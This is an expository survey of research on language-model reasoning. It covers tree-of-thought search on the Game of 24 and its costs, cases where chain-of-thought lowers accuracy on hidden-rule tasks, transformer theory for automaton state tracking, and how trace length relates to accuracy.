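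Kang and colleagues explain the contrast through computational complexity. They place the Game of 24 among problems whose solutions are short and easy to check, but which probably have no efficient rule for finding them. The argument strictly applies only to versions with more and more numbers, since a computer can easily solve the puzzle with four. But even with four numbers, a player has to look ahead to see, for example, that 4 + 9 is a bad start from 4, 9, 10 and 13.

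### What the search cost

ToT generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, some 80 times as many as the 67 or so in a single CoT attempt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put ToT's running cost at 100 times that of the unaided model, and CoT's at 10 times. They measured the benefit of such techniques by how much extra training computation would bring the same improvement, but did not have enough data to do this for ToT.

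A fairer comparison is with the best of 100 chains, which solved 49% of the puzzles and cost $0.47 per puzzle. ToT solved 74% and cost $0.74 per puzzle, about 60% more. It used fewer output tokens than the chains, which took 6,700 per puzzle, but it cost more because it sends the model many separate prompts, which add input tokens. (Yao and colleagues list 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle for ToT, but at GPT-4's 2023 prices the reported cost implies nearly 14,000, so the listed number is probably a mistake.)

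Wang, Jain and colleagues made budget the subject of their study. They compared several elaborate prompting methods with self-consistency at equal numbers of tokens or model calls, and on most tasks the elaborate methods lost their advantage. ToT with GPT-4 was an exception. On the Game of 24, the alternatives levelled off early, so giving them ToT's budget did not help them catch up. With GPT-3.5, the authors concluded that ToT lagged well behind simple sampling. Their detailed results are more mixed:

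| Model | Method | Top answer correct | Any answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 chains | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | ToT, five states | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 chains | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | ToT, five states | 25% | 35% |

With GPT-3.5, ToT scores lower only in the last column, which is a best-of-k score. When each method gives only one answer, ToT scores higher with both models. But the last column is more relevant for this puzzle because equations are easy to check. A GPT-3.5 user in 2023 would have done better by sampling 100 chains and checking them than by using a tree search.

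### Proposer and rater

An experimenter can have one model propose the steps and another rate the results. Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Wang, Jain and colleagues repeated it with somewhat different prompts. These are the shares of puzzles solved:

| Proposer | Rater | Yao and colleagues | Wang, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 68% |
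| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | Random choice | not tested | 0% |

A weaker rater lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, and a weaker proposer lowered it by more than 40. Using GPT-3.5 as the rater also cut the price of a 100-puzzle run from about $160 to $34. The search does need a rater, though. When the program discarded states at random (last row), the top answer was never correct, even though GPT-4 was still proposing the steps. This fits a tree with few live states, since random choices soon lose them all. Asking for one rating instead of three lowered the score only from 74% to 73%.

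Chen, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Meta's open Llama models. They report the average share of returned answers that were correct, a stricter measure than the share of puzzles solved. ToT scored 33.8% when a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was both proposer and rater, and 33.4% when an 8-billion-parameter model did the rating instead. The larger model scored 10.4% with CoT. When the 8-billion-parameter model was the proposer, ToT scored at most 1.9%, below the 2.3% that this model got by answering directly.

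They conclude that a larger rater brings only marginal gains, but their results support this only above a certain rater size. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did the rating, the large proposer's score fell from 33.4% to 10.8%, about what CoT achieves without search. The rater has to be good enough to keep the partial solutions that can still reach 24.

The same study measured the quality of proposals at each step. Fewer than a quarter of the proposed first and second steps were viable. At the third step, where only two numbers are left, even an 8-billion-parameter model got more than 78% right. Quality fell again when the model had to merge its three equations into one final expression, and small models often copied an example from the prompt instead. In some ToT failures, therefore, the search had found a solution but the model could not write it as a single expression.

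In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) argue that whether tree search is worthwhile depends on the rater, which must be at least 90% accurate. This seems to contradict the findings above. Their tasks were writing database queries and solving GSM8K problems in Python, with CodeLlama-13B as the only proposer. To control accuracy, they simulated a rater that had access to the right answer but reversed its score a set fraction of the time. At 90% accuracy, tree search did better than generating a few complete programs and picking the one with the highest score, but at 80% or less it did worse.

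Tree search lost its advantage when real models were the raters. On Spider, a set of database questions, tree search scored 67.5% with the best real rater, and the simple method scored 70.3%. With a perfect rater, they would have scored 76.2% and 71.0%, respectively. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. In 17 of the 28 Spider cases where tree search lost to the simple method, the rater had scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a bad partial program had a high score, the search explored little else.

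Differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. A partly solved Game of 24 is a smaller Game of 24, which a model can judge directly. A partial database query is much harder to judge, so Chen, White and colleagues had the model finish each partial program several times and rated the finished versions, which is also why their search was so slow. Their search always continued from only the highest-scoring partial program, while the search of Yao and colleagues carries five states into each round. If four of eight candidates can still lead to 24 and the search keeps five, the rater can make several mistakes without losing the solution.

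Mistakes matter more in crosswords, where the depth-first search of Yao and colleagues abandoned a branch as soon as GPT-4 judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. Turning this pruning off lowered the share of correct words from 60% to 41.5%, so the judgements helped on average. But the search without pruning found full solutions to 4 of the 20 puzzles, including 3 that the pruned search had missed.

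Sharon's 2026 paper describes ToT in terms of classical search, with the Game of 24 program as a beam search and the model's rating as its heuristic. Sharon points out that none of the ToT systems in the survey calculates its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. They all rely on learned guesses, so they lose the guarantees of classical algorithms such as A*, which can prove that a solution is the best one.

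In the Game of 24, a program could easily rate the intermediate states in place of the language model. Three leftover numbers allow only 18 × 6 = 108 paths, and a program that tried them all would rate every state correctly. A program could also propose the steps, leaving the model nothing to do. The puzzle is useful for measuring how well a model proposes steps and rates states, but solving it doesn't require tree-of-thought prompting.

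Levin tree search, which Pendurkar and Sharon applied to the Game of 24 in 2025, avoids the extra model calls needed to rate states. It instead uses the probability that the model assigned to each step when generating it. The program always expands the state with the lowest value of d/π, where d is the number of steps so far and π is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the model gives one first step a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1. The resulting states have values of 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10, so the program expands the first. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.25, its value is 2/(0.5 × 0.25) = 16, so the program expands the state with value 10 next. The method works only if the steps the model gives high probabilities are also the ones that lead to 24.

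### StyleBench: a tree in name only

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, compared five prompting styles on 15 open models and five tasks, including the Game of 24. For Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model of medium size by their grouping, they report these scores on the puzzle:

| Style | What the prompt asks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | Every step written out | 17.6% |
| Chain-of-Draft | A short draft, then a refinement | 22.8% |
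| Sketch-of-Thought | Equations and symbols with few words | 24.4% |
| "Tree-of-Thought" | A discussion between three imagined experts | 16.4% |
| Algorithm-of-Thought | A forward analysis, then a backward check | 15.4% |

The fourth row comes from a single prompt with no search program behind it, so it is not evidence about tree search. That prompt scored about the same as the ordinary CoT prompt. The two best styles may owe some of their lead to worked examples rather than brevity. In the sample prompts that Guo and colleagues publish, only those two of the five styles include worked examples.

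They also used reinforcement learning to train the same model to choose a style for each problem, with a bonus for inventing a new style that worked. This raised the score on the puzzle to 34.4%, a larger gain than switching between any of the fixed styles produced. In one example, the trained model named its approach "Pair-and-Target Search" and looked for pairs whose result would combine easily with the remaining numbers. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, it found 4 × (7 − 8/8).

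Some of the marking in *StyleBench* is wrong. One case study gives five models the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10 and counts "no solution" as correct, even though it also lists a solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2. As a result, a 3-billion-parameter model gets a success rate of 80% without producing a single valid equation. *StyleBench* counts 8 of the 25 responses in that case study as right, but only 3 were. Elsewhere it gives (12 ÷ 3) × (3 + 3) as the solution for 3, 3, 12 and 12, although this uses three 3s and only one 12. A correct solution is 12 + 12 + 3 − 3. A few lines of code would have caught both errors. It is unclear whether such errors affect the main scores.

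### Searching inside one trace

That case study also included a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It found a solution with the Sketch-of-Thought prompt, which asks for the fewest words of the five prompts, and gave no final answer with the other four. Guo and colleagues describe those four responses as "endless calculations" or "chaotic exploration". They had limited every response to 2,048 tokens, which is very little for a model that normally reasons at length before it answers.

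Writing out every possible first and second step takes 36 + 36 × 18 = 684 lines. A model needs no more than that if it can tell whether the last two numbers make 24, and the Llama experiments suggest that even small models of 2024 were good at this last step. GPT-4's chains in 2023 used about 17 tokens per line, so the complete search would take about 12,000 tokens. The 2,048-token limit leaves room for only about 120 lines. The reasoning models of 2026 can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, so they can search the whole tree in a single response if they keep track of which branches they have tried. If they choose branches sensibly, they would usually finish much sooner.

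Long reasoning traces remove the limitation that made CoT look so weak in 2023. A model can try 4 + 9, find that 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, and start again, without an external program to manage the branches. Tree search has contributed to this change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describe how developers train models on good solutions found by search, so that the models learn to do some of the deliberating themselves. They consider external tree search most effective when the final answer can be checked reliably, as it can in Game of 24.

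Larger versions of the puzzle would be harder for both reasoning models and ToT programs. In Countdown, a number game named after a British television show, the player usually gets six numbers and a different target each time. With n numbers, there are 3ⁿ⁻¹ × n! × (n − 1)! paths that use all of them, which gives 3,888 for n = 4 and 20,995,200 for n = 6. A single trace can't list that many paths, and a ToT program that makes a model call at every state can't visit them all. Rating a state also becomes much harder, because the five numbers left after the first step still allow 233,280 paths. With six numbers, both approaches depend on the model's judgement of which partial results look promising, whereas an ordinary program can still check every path.

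## Inferring rules from examples: where written steps lower accuracy

In some symbolic tasks, unlike the Game of 24, the model isn't told the rule and has to infer it from a few examples, as people do with number series in an intelligence test. These tasks have produced some of the clearest cases of CoT lowering accuracy on problems with exact answers. A model that writes out its steps usually has to put the rule into words before applying it, which isn't necessary when it answers directly.

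### A rule that fits two examples out of three

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, give this problem:

```
[81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89]           ->  [41, 0, 89]
[43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22]          ->  [22]
[20, 89, 0, 53, 73]              ->  [53, 73]
[18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]  ->  ?
```

The hidden rule is to keep everything after the first 0, so the answer is [53, 40, 93]. Suppose a model looks at the first and third examples and writes "drop the first three numbers". That rule works for both of them but fails on the second, where it gives [83, 0, 22]. If the model doesn't check the rule, it answers [21, 0, 53, 40, 93] for the new list. The same model might well have been right under direct answering. In every example the output copies the end of the list from just after a 0, and a model can continue that pattern without describing it.

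A wrong written rule doesn't always determine the model's answer, though. When Zheng and colleagues gave this problem to Llama 3.1 405B, it wrote that the output contains each number that follows a larger one, skipping zeros. This rule contradicts the second example and would give [89, 21, 53, 40] for the new list, but the model answered [53, 40, 93].

### Nine benchmarks with hidden rules

Zheng and colleagues ran 16 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on nine benchmarks with 8,594 problems in all. Every prompt for a problem contained the same examples, without any reasoning. Average accuracy was:

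| Benchmark | Direct answering | CoT | ReAct | "Tree-of-Thought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (grids) | 10.0% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| MiniARC (small grids) | 17.1% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| 1D-ARC (single rows) | 41.3% | 34.9% | 28.5% | 27.9% |
| RAVEN (rows of symbols) | 17.3% | 7.4% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| List Function (number lists) | 44.6% | 38.8% | 35.3% | 31.6% |
| SCAN (commands into actions) | 62.8% | 60.0% | 57.4% | 51.3% |
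| MiniSCAN (invented words) | 20.9% | 17.2% | 15.7% | 15.4% |
| COGS (sentences into an artificial language) | 19.7% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| SALT (English into an artificial language) | 37.7% | 34.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% |

Overall, direct answering beat CoT by 5.1 percentage points, ReAct by 8.0 and the prompt labelled tree-of-thought by 9.6. Its relative lead over CoT was 42% on the symbolic benchmarks and 10% on the textual ones. On COGS and List Function, the lead grew as the number of examples rose from 3 to 15.

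The last two columns are weaker evidence than they look. The "Tree-of-Thought" scores again come from a single prompt about three imagined experts, with no tree search. ReAct normally alternates reasoning with calls to an outside tool, but here the model had no tool and had to write the "observations" itself. Some of the ReAct scores also look like formatting failures. Mistral Small 3 solved 47.5% of the 1D-ARC problems directly but none of the 901 with ReAct, which is hard to explain by bad reasoning alone. Formatting may also account for part of the CoT gap, since the models had to return their reasoning and answer as fields in a structured format.

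The effect varied by model. GPT-4o's accuracy on MiniSCAN fell from 35.8% to 20.6% when it wrote out its reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3's rose from 54.9% to 58.3% on the number lists, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 51.0% to 57.4% on SCAN.

### Strings from artificial grammars

Psychologists have long given people strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar and asked whether new strings follow the same grammar. People can often tell without being able to explain how. In some studies, they did worse when told to look for a rule they could put into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, predicted that CoT would likewise make language models do worse on this task.

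They generated 100 random grammars. Each is a small diagram, much like a DFA, with letters on the arrows between six nodes, and any path from the start node to the end node spells a valid string. The model saw 15 valid strings of up to eight letters and had to answer "Yes" or "No" for a new one. Half of the new strings were valid, and the other half were valid strings with one letter replaced. This made 4,400 questions, on which guessing would score 50%. The results describe models of 2024:

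| Model | Direct answering | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Most of these models were not much better than chance to begin with, so they had little to lose. The striking result is GPT-4o's.

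The paper's best-known number, a drop of 36.3 points, is the difference between two models' scores. On a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. GPT-4o's own accuracy also fell when it wrote out steps. On 440 strings from ten of the grammars, it scored 94.0% directly, 62.5% with CoT and 64.6% with a small tree-of-thought program. That program had the model write five explanations and then vote five times for the best one. Because it had only one level, it chose among finished explanations and never searched through partial ones. In a separate experiment with two grammars, *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) also found GPT-4o generally more accurate than a reasoning model, o3-mini.

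Direct answering may do so well here because a model can reject some invalid strings from their letter pairs alone, without knowing the grammar. Suppose every string in a simple grammar starts with T, continues with any number of P's and ends with KS, and the examples are TKS, TPKS and TPPKS. Replacing the K in TPKS with an S gives TPSS, which can be rejected because the pairs PS and SS don't occur in any example.

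But a written procedure could use the same clue by listing the neighbouring pairs in the new string and looking for each one in the examples. It would sometimes go wrong, because 15 strings can miss a legal pair, but it would probably do much better than 64%. The low CoT scores therefore seem to come more from what the models wrote when asked to reason than from any limit on written steps. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes from this line of work that verbal reasoning may be counterproductive on tasks that rely on "implicit cognition". That is hard to use as a guideline, since the same task can have both an implicit solution and an easy written one.

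Liu and colleagues also tested a rule with exceptions. A model had to learn yes-or-no labels for ten vehicles, going through the list up to 15 times and getting feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it completely. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to label the whole list correctly when answering directly and 12.5 with CoT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 and 6.4. With CoT, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight correct labels out of ten, the number the general rule gets right, even though the correct labels were in its context.

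Liu and colleagues chose their tasks because people do worse on them when they deliberate, so the results don't show how often CoT lowers accuracy in general. The version of their paper published in 2025 reports mixed effects on three other tasks of that kind.

### Hidden rules in four games

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models state the hidden rule itself. They created variants of chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, and showed the models short transcripts of legal play. The variants combined ordinary rules with special ones, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

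Most of the eight models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one special chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reached 55–65% accuracy, while the reasoning models stayed below 25%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways. For example, two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion. The grading was also inexact, because GPT-4o, one of the models tested, judged whether each stated rule matched the true one.

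The more useful part of the study is its analysis of how reasoning fails. Jin and colleagues distinguish three errors:

- In a decomposition error, the model works on the wrong sub-question, such as the colours of the cards when the rule concerns their numbers.
- In a solving error, the sub-question is reasonable but the model gets it wrong.
- In a summary error, the model stops too early or too late and commits to a wrong final answer.

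They describe the error in the model's guess after step k as eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ + γε. Here γ is how far a step moves the guess, α is how well the sub-question is aimed, and ε is the random noise from solving it, which every step adds. With γ = 0.5, a perfectly aimed question (α = 1) halves the previous error, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter.

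Jin and colleagues derive from this a single best length for a trace, after which the expected error rises. An intermediate best length requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones. If γ is constant and α and ε are drawn independently from the same distributions at each step, the expected squared error can only keep falling, keep rising or stay level, so their result doesn't follow.

Two annotators classified the failed traces of three reasoning models. Depending on the game and model, solving errors made up 79–95% of the failures, decomposition errors 3–14% and summary errors 1–8%. The most common solving error, at 40–61% of all failures, was doing arithmetic where it made no sense, for instance on card suits or chess pieces. The other solving errors were rules generalised from too few examples, like "drop the first three numbers", and rules with no support in the transcript. These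 three types cover most ways of writing down a wrong rule, which helps explain why solving errors were so common.

Jin and colleagues then changed the prompts, with one remedy for each type of error. A template made the model identify the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against further cases. Worked examples showed how to solve sub-questions without arithmetic. A limit of 1,000 tokens discouraged long traces. In chess and the dice game, guided reasoning raised accuracy on several special rules by 20–40%. In most games, the three remedies together made the reasoning models more accurate than the models without built-in reasoning, though the combination did not always beat the best single remedy. Worked examples also give the model extra information, which might have helped the models without built-in reasoning too.

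### Length, wrong rules or the prompt

A trace puts text between the examples and the answer, and this distance could lower accuracy whatever the text contains. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number between 50 and 400 before answering. This filler ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens, compared with 150 to 500 for a typical CoT trace. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. On MiniARC and COGS, however, filler lowered accuracy less than CoT did, even when the filler was longer.

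In the opposite test, they kept the reasoning but removed the distance it puts between the examples and the answer. They cut the final answer from a model's own trace and placed the rest before the examples. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary CoT but still lower than with direct answering. Distance therefore explains part of the loss, and the content of the reasoning also lowers accuracy.

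The written reasoning is weakest at finding the rule. In separate tests on the number lists and MiniSCAN, models were better at applying the true rule when given it than at inferring it from examples. On MiniSCAN, they both inferred and applied the rule correctly on only 5.3% of the problems, yet CoT got about 17% right, so many of its correct answers must have come without a correct rule, as Llama's did.

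Zheng and colleagues explain this by two processes working together. The explicit process follows the written rule, while the implicit one continues the pattern, as in direct answering. In their account, CoT adds a poor explicit process and weakens the implicit one by moving the examples further from the answer. To estimate each contribution, they looked at the problems CoT had solved. Cases where the written rule was wrong but direct answering succeeded outnumbered cases where the rule was right but direct answering failed, by 7.5 to 1 on the number lists and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the direct answers come from separate runs, and a problem that a model gets right directly may simply be easy.

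*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a written conclusion can override everything else. In an experiment on a model that makes navigation decisions, replacing the model's reasoning trace with a mismatched one cut accuracy from 72.1% to 11.8%, and reversing only the direction words in its own trace lowered it almost as much. That model was trained for a very different task, so the effect may not be as large on number lists.

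But correct rules tend to go with correct answers. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the hidden rule better also acted more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports the same tendency for tasks that combine images and text. Stating a rule is therefore probably not harmful in itself.

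The prompt's contribution is the hardest to isolate. Worked chains like those in the letter-string prompts would reveal the answer when the rule is hidden, so Zheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used a general request to reason. Their results therefore apply to reasoning without a suggested procedure. The gains that Jin and colleagues got from templates and worked examples suggest that a good part of the harm comes from not specifying a procedure.

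### Reasoning models on hidden rules

A reasoning model can propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another, which should let it correct the mistake in "drop the first three numbers". Zheng and colleagues tested three such models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% accuracy, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 26.5% under direct answering, but used roughly 13 times as many tokens. V3 with prompted CoT averaged only 12.8%. Long reasoning thus seems to have recovered the accuracy lost with CoT prompting, but added little beyond that. The smaller reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B averaged 18.7% and 13.5%.

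Reasoning models did much better in *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025), which took 693 functions from introductory programming problems and gave models between 4 and 2,048 input-output examples. Of the 15 models tested, o1-mini and o1-preview were clearly the best. The top score was just under 70%, while GPT-4o stayed below 40%. These are again different models, but the type of rule may also matter, because a function from a programming exercise is easy to write down and check, whereas a random grammar is awkward to describe.

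For 2026, the cleanest comparison uses pictures. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StemBind*, gave models 2,298 visual puzzles and ran several models both with and without thinking mode. For each puzzle, one question asked the model to pick the correct rule and another asked it to solve the whole puzzle:

| Model | Rule, direct | Change with thinking (points) | Whole puzzle, direct | Change with thinking (points) |
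|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.1% | −1.8 | 31.8% | −4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.2% | −1.4 | 30.7% | −4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3% | −2.9 | 35.9% | −4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 44.7% | −3.8 | 42.2% | −6.8 |
| Grok 4.2 beta | 31.3% | −1.1 | 28.1% | −3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.4% | −4.8 | 41.3% | −7.2 |

The losses are small next to GPT-4o's on artificial grammars, but they all go in the same direction. Thinking did slightly improve answers about what the pictures showed. Unlike in the 2025 experiments, the main difficulty was applying the rule, possibly because models picked it from a list, which is easier than formulating one. Across 24 models without thinking, even when a model had described the picture correctly and picked the right rule, it chose the wrong solution 51.2% of the time.

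The "direct" runs may have included reasoning. Thinking is always on in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that models with thinking switched off often reason in the visible answer instead. Each run also had a fixed token limit, which could have cut off some of the longer traces. The pattern also extends beyond hidden rules, since *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking mode sometimes lowered accuracy on character-level tasks with a known procedure.

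## Following an automaton step by step: how long a trace should be

When a task states its rule, the model only has to apply it. Running a DFA on a string is about the simplest task of this kind, because every step is a lookup. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, use the example of checking whether the string 00110 contains an even number of 1s. The two-state machine for an even number of a's works here too, with 1s in place of a's:

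| Symbol read | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | even | even | odd | even | even |

With CoT, the model can write these five states one after another, and the last one is the answer.

### Why written states help a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use attention to collect information from earlier positions. The result of one layer is available only to the layers above it. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to produce its next token, however long the string is. Once the model writes a state down, that state enters the bottom layer as a new token, and the whole stack is available for the next step.

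A model of fixed depth doesn't have to follow every automaton one symbol at a time. For parity, it can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even. It could also work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. This takes only ten rounds for 1,000 symbols, but longer strings need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

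For some automata there is probably no method that works at a fixed depth. The standard example, which *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses, amounts to following five cups while someone keeps swapping them. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order, so counting the swaps isn't enough. The number of states doesn't determine the difficulty. Following one cup takes only five states and is just as hard to do at a fixed depth, whereas counting modulo 1,000 takes 1,000 states and is possible at a fixed depth.

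*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels according to how a variable changes:

| Level | Change | Example in code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variable gets a value once | let x = 4 |
| 2 | A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| 3 | The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 |
| 4 | Two variables swap values | (x, y) = (y, x) |

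Parity belongs to level 3 and the cups to level 4. The paper proves that a common idealised model of the transformer can handle exactly the first three levels without written steps. The proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, an unproved but widely believed conjecture that, roughly, circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that written steps remove this limit. For every regular language, meaning a set of strings that some DFA accepts, there is a transformer that decides whether a string x belongs to it in |x| + 1 decoding steps, where |x| is the length of the string. For 00110 this takes six steps, five for the states and one for the verdict. The proof follows the same procedure as the table above. At each step the latest token holds the current state, attention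 fetches the next symbol of the string, and a small network looks up the next state.

Far fewer steps would not guarantee this. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about ten steps for 1,000 symbols), the model gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem where so few steps would help. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

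### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training will find them. The proof also relies on an idealised form of attention. To fetch the right symbol, the transformer compares positions q and k using the score (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)), which equals 1 only when q = k. For positions 100 and 101, the score is about five billionths below 1. Idealised attention still picks the exact maximum, but attention in a trained model blends several positions, so the model would need a more robust way to keep its place in the string.

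*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that its formal models of CoT fix the number of intermediate tokens in advance. This is another simplification, because a chatbot has to determine when to stop as it generates text.

The results on what transformers cannot do without written steps apply only to strings of unlimited length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) warns that they don't establish why a model fails on a particular finite input. A model might well follow 20 swaps correctly without writing anything. Conversely, trained models can fail where the theory allows success. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes learned level 1, the easiest level, at those lengths. They failed on much longer sequences, even though level 1 in principle needs no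 written steps.

### The trace length with the highest accuracy

The transformer in the proof never makes a mistake, so the only drawback of taking a step for every symbol is the extra time. A real model can make a mistake at every step, which makes it worth handling several symbols at once. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of its lines when it updates the state after each symbol, on 2% when each line covers five symbols, and on 30% when each line covers twenty. For a string of 100 symbols, a trace of 100 lines is free of mistakes 37% of the time, one of 20 lines 67%, and one of 5 lines 17%. Under these assumptions, the best number of symbols per line is the same for every string, so the best trace length grows in proportion to the length of the string.

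Lee and colleagues looked for such a best length in 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They used ten tasks that a DFA can represent, such as following a pointer around a circular array, checking whether brackets match, and tracking football players who swap positions. The prompts describe the rules in words, without showing the automaton. They don't specify a length, because the models' answers already varied enough in length. Lee and colleagues grouped the answers by length, measured the accuracy of each group, and called the length with the highest accuracy the critical length.

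Some group always has the highest accuracy, even if the differences are only noise, so the existence of a peak isn't very informative. How the peak moves is more interesting. The experiments separately varied the run length, meaning the number of state changes, and the number of states. Across eleven models, the correlation between critical length and run length averaged about 0.8 and was never below 0.60. The correlation with the number of states averaged only 0.23, but ranged from −0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B.

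This agrees with the theorem, in which the number of steps depends on the string and not on the size of the automaton. A larger state space only makes each state a little longer to write, as when a pointer into an array of 1,000 positions needs up to three digits instead of one. However, the measure of states is rough. For the football players it is the number of players, although five players can be arranged in 120 ways, and in one task the number of people is used as both the run length and the number of states. The result also applies only to following an automaton, and the number of states matters much more when a model has to build one.

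Lee and colleagues used the run length and number of states to predict the critical length for held-out problem sizes, and kept only the answers whose length was close to it. Accuracy rose by up to 3.8 points; for DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 94.3% to 97.0%. This filtering works whether long traces cause errors or are merely a sign of them. Lee and colleagues leave open why accuracy falls beyond the peak. Automata theory does not explain the drop, because a model that has reached the right final state could keep restating it without harm.

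### Long traces as a cause or a symptom

Models write more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so comparing long and short traces across problems can't show whether length does damage. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, compared traces for the same question instead. They drew 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models and excluded those that hit the token limit. The average accuracy on three sets of contest mathematics problems was:

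| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The first row has the largest accuracy gap between picking the shortest trace and picking the longest, 34.5 points. For every model, picking the longest trace lowered accuracy more than picking the shortest raised it. An unusually long trace is therefore a clearer sign that an answer is wrong than an unusually short one is that it is right.

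Hard questions still need long traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the questions and 14,400 on the hardest third. Its wrong answers to easy questions averaged 13,700 tokens, fewer than its correct answers to hard ones. A single length limit for all questions would therefore cut off many good traces.

Even for a single question, an error may make the trace longer, because a model that goes wrong early can run into contradictions, backtrack and write more. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used an average of 352 of them in incorrect traces and 95 in correct ones. This difference would appear whether backtracking causes errors or errors cause backtracking.

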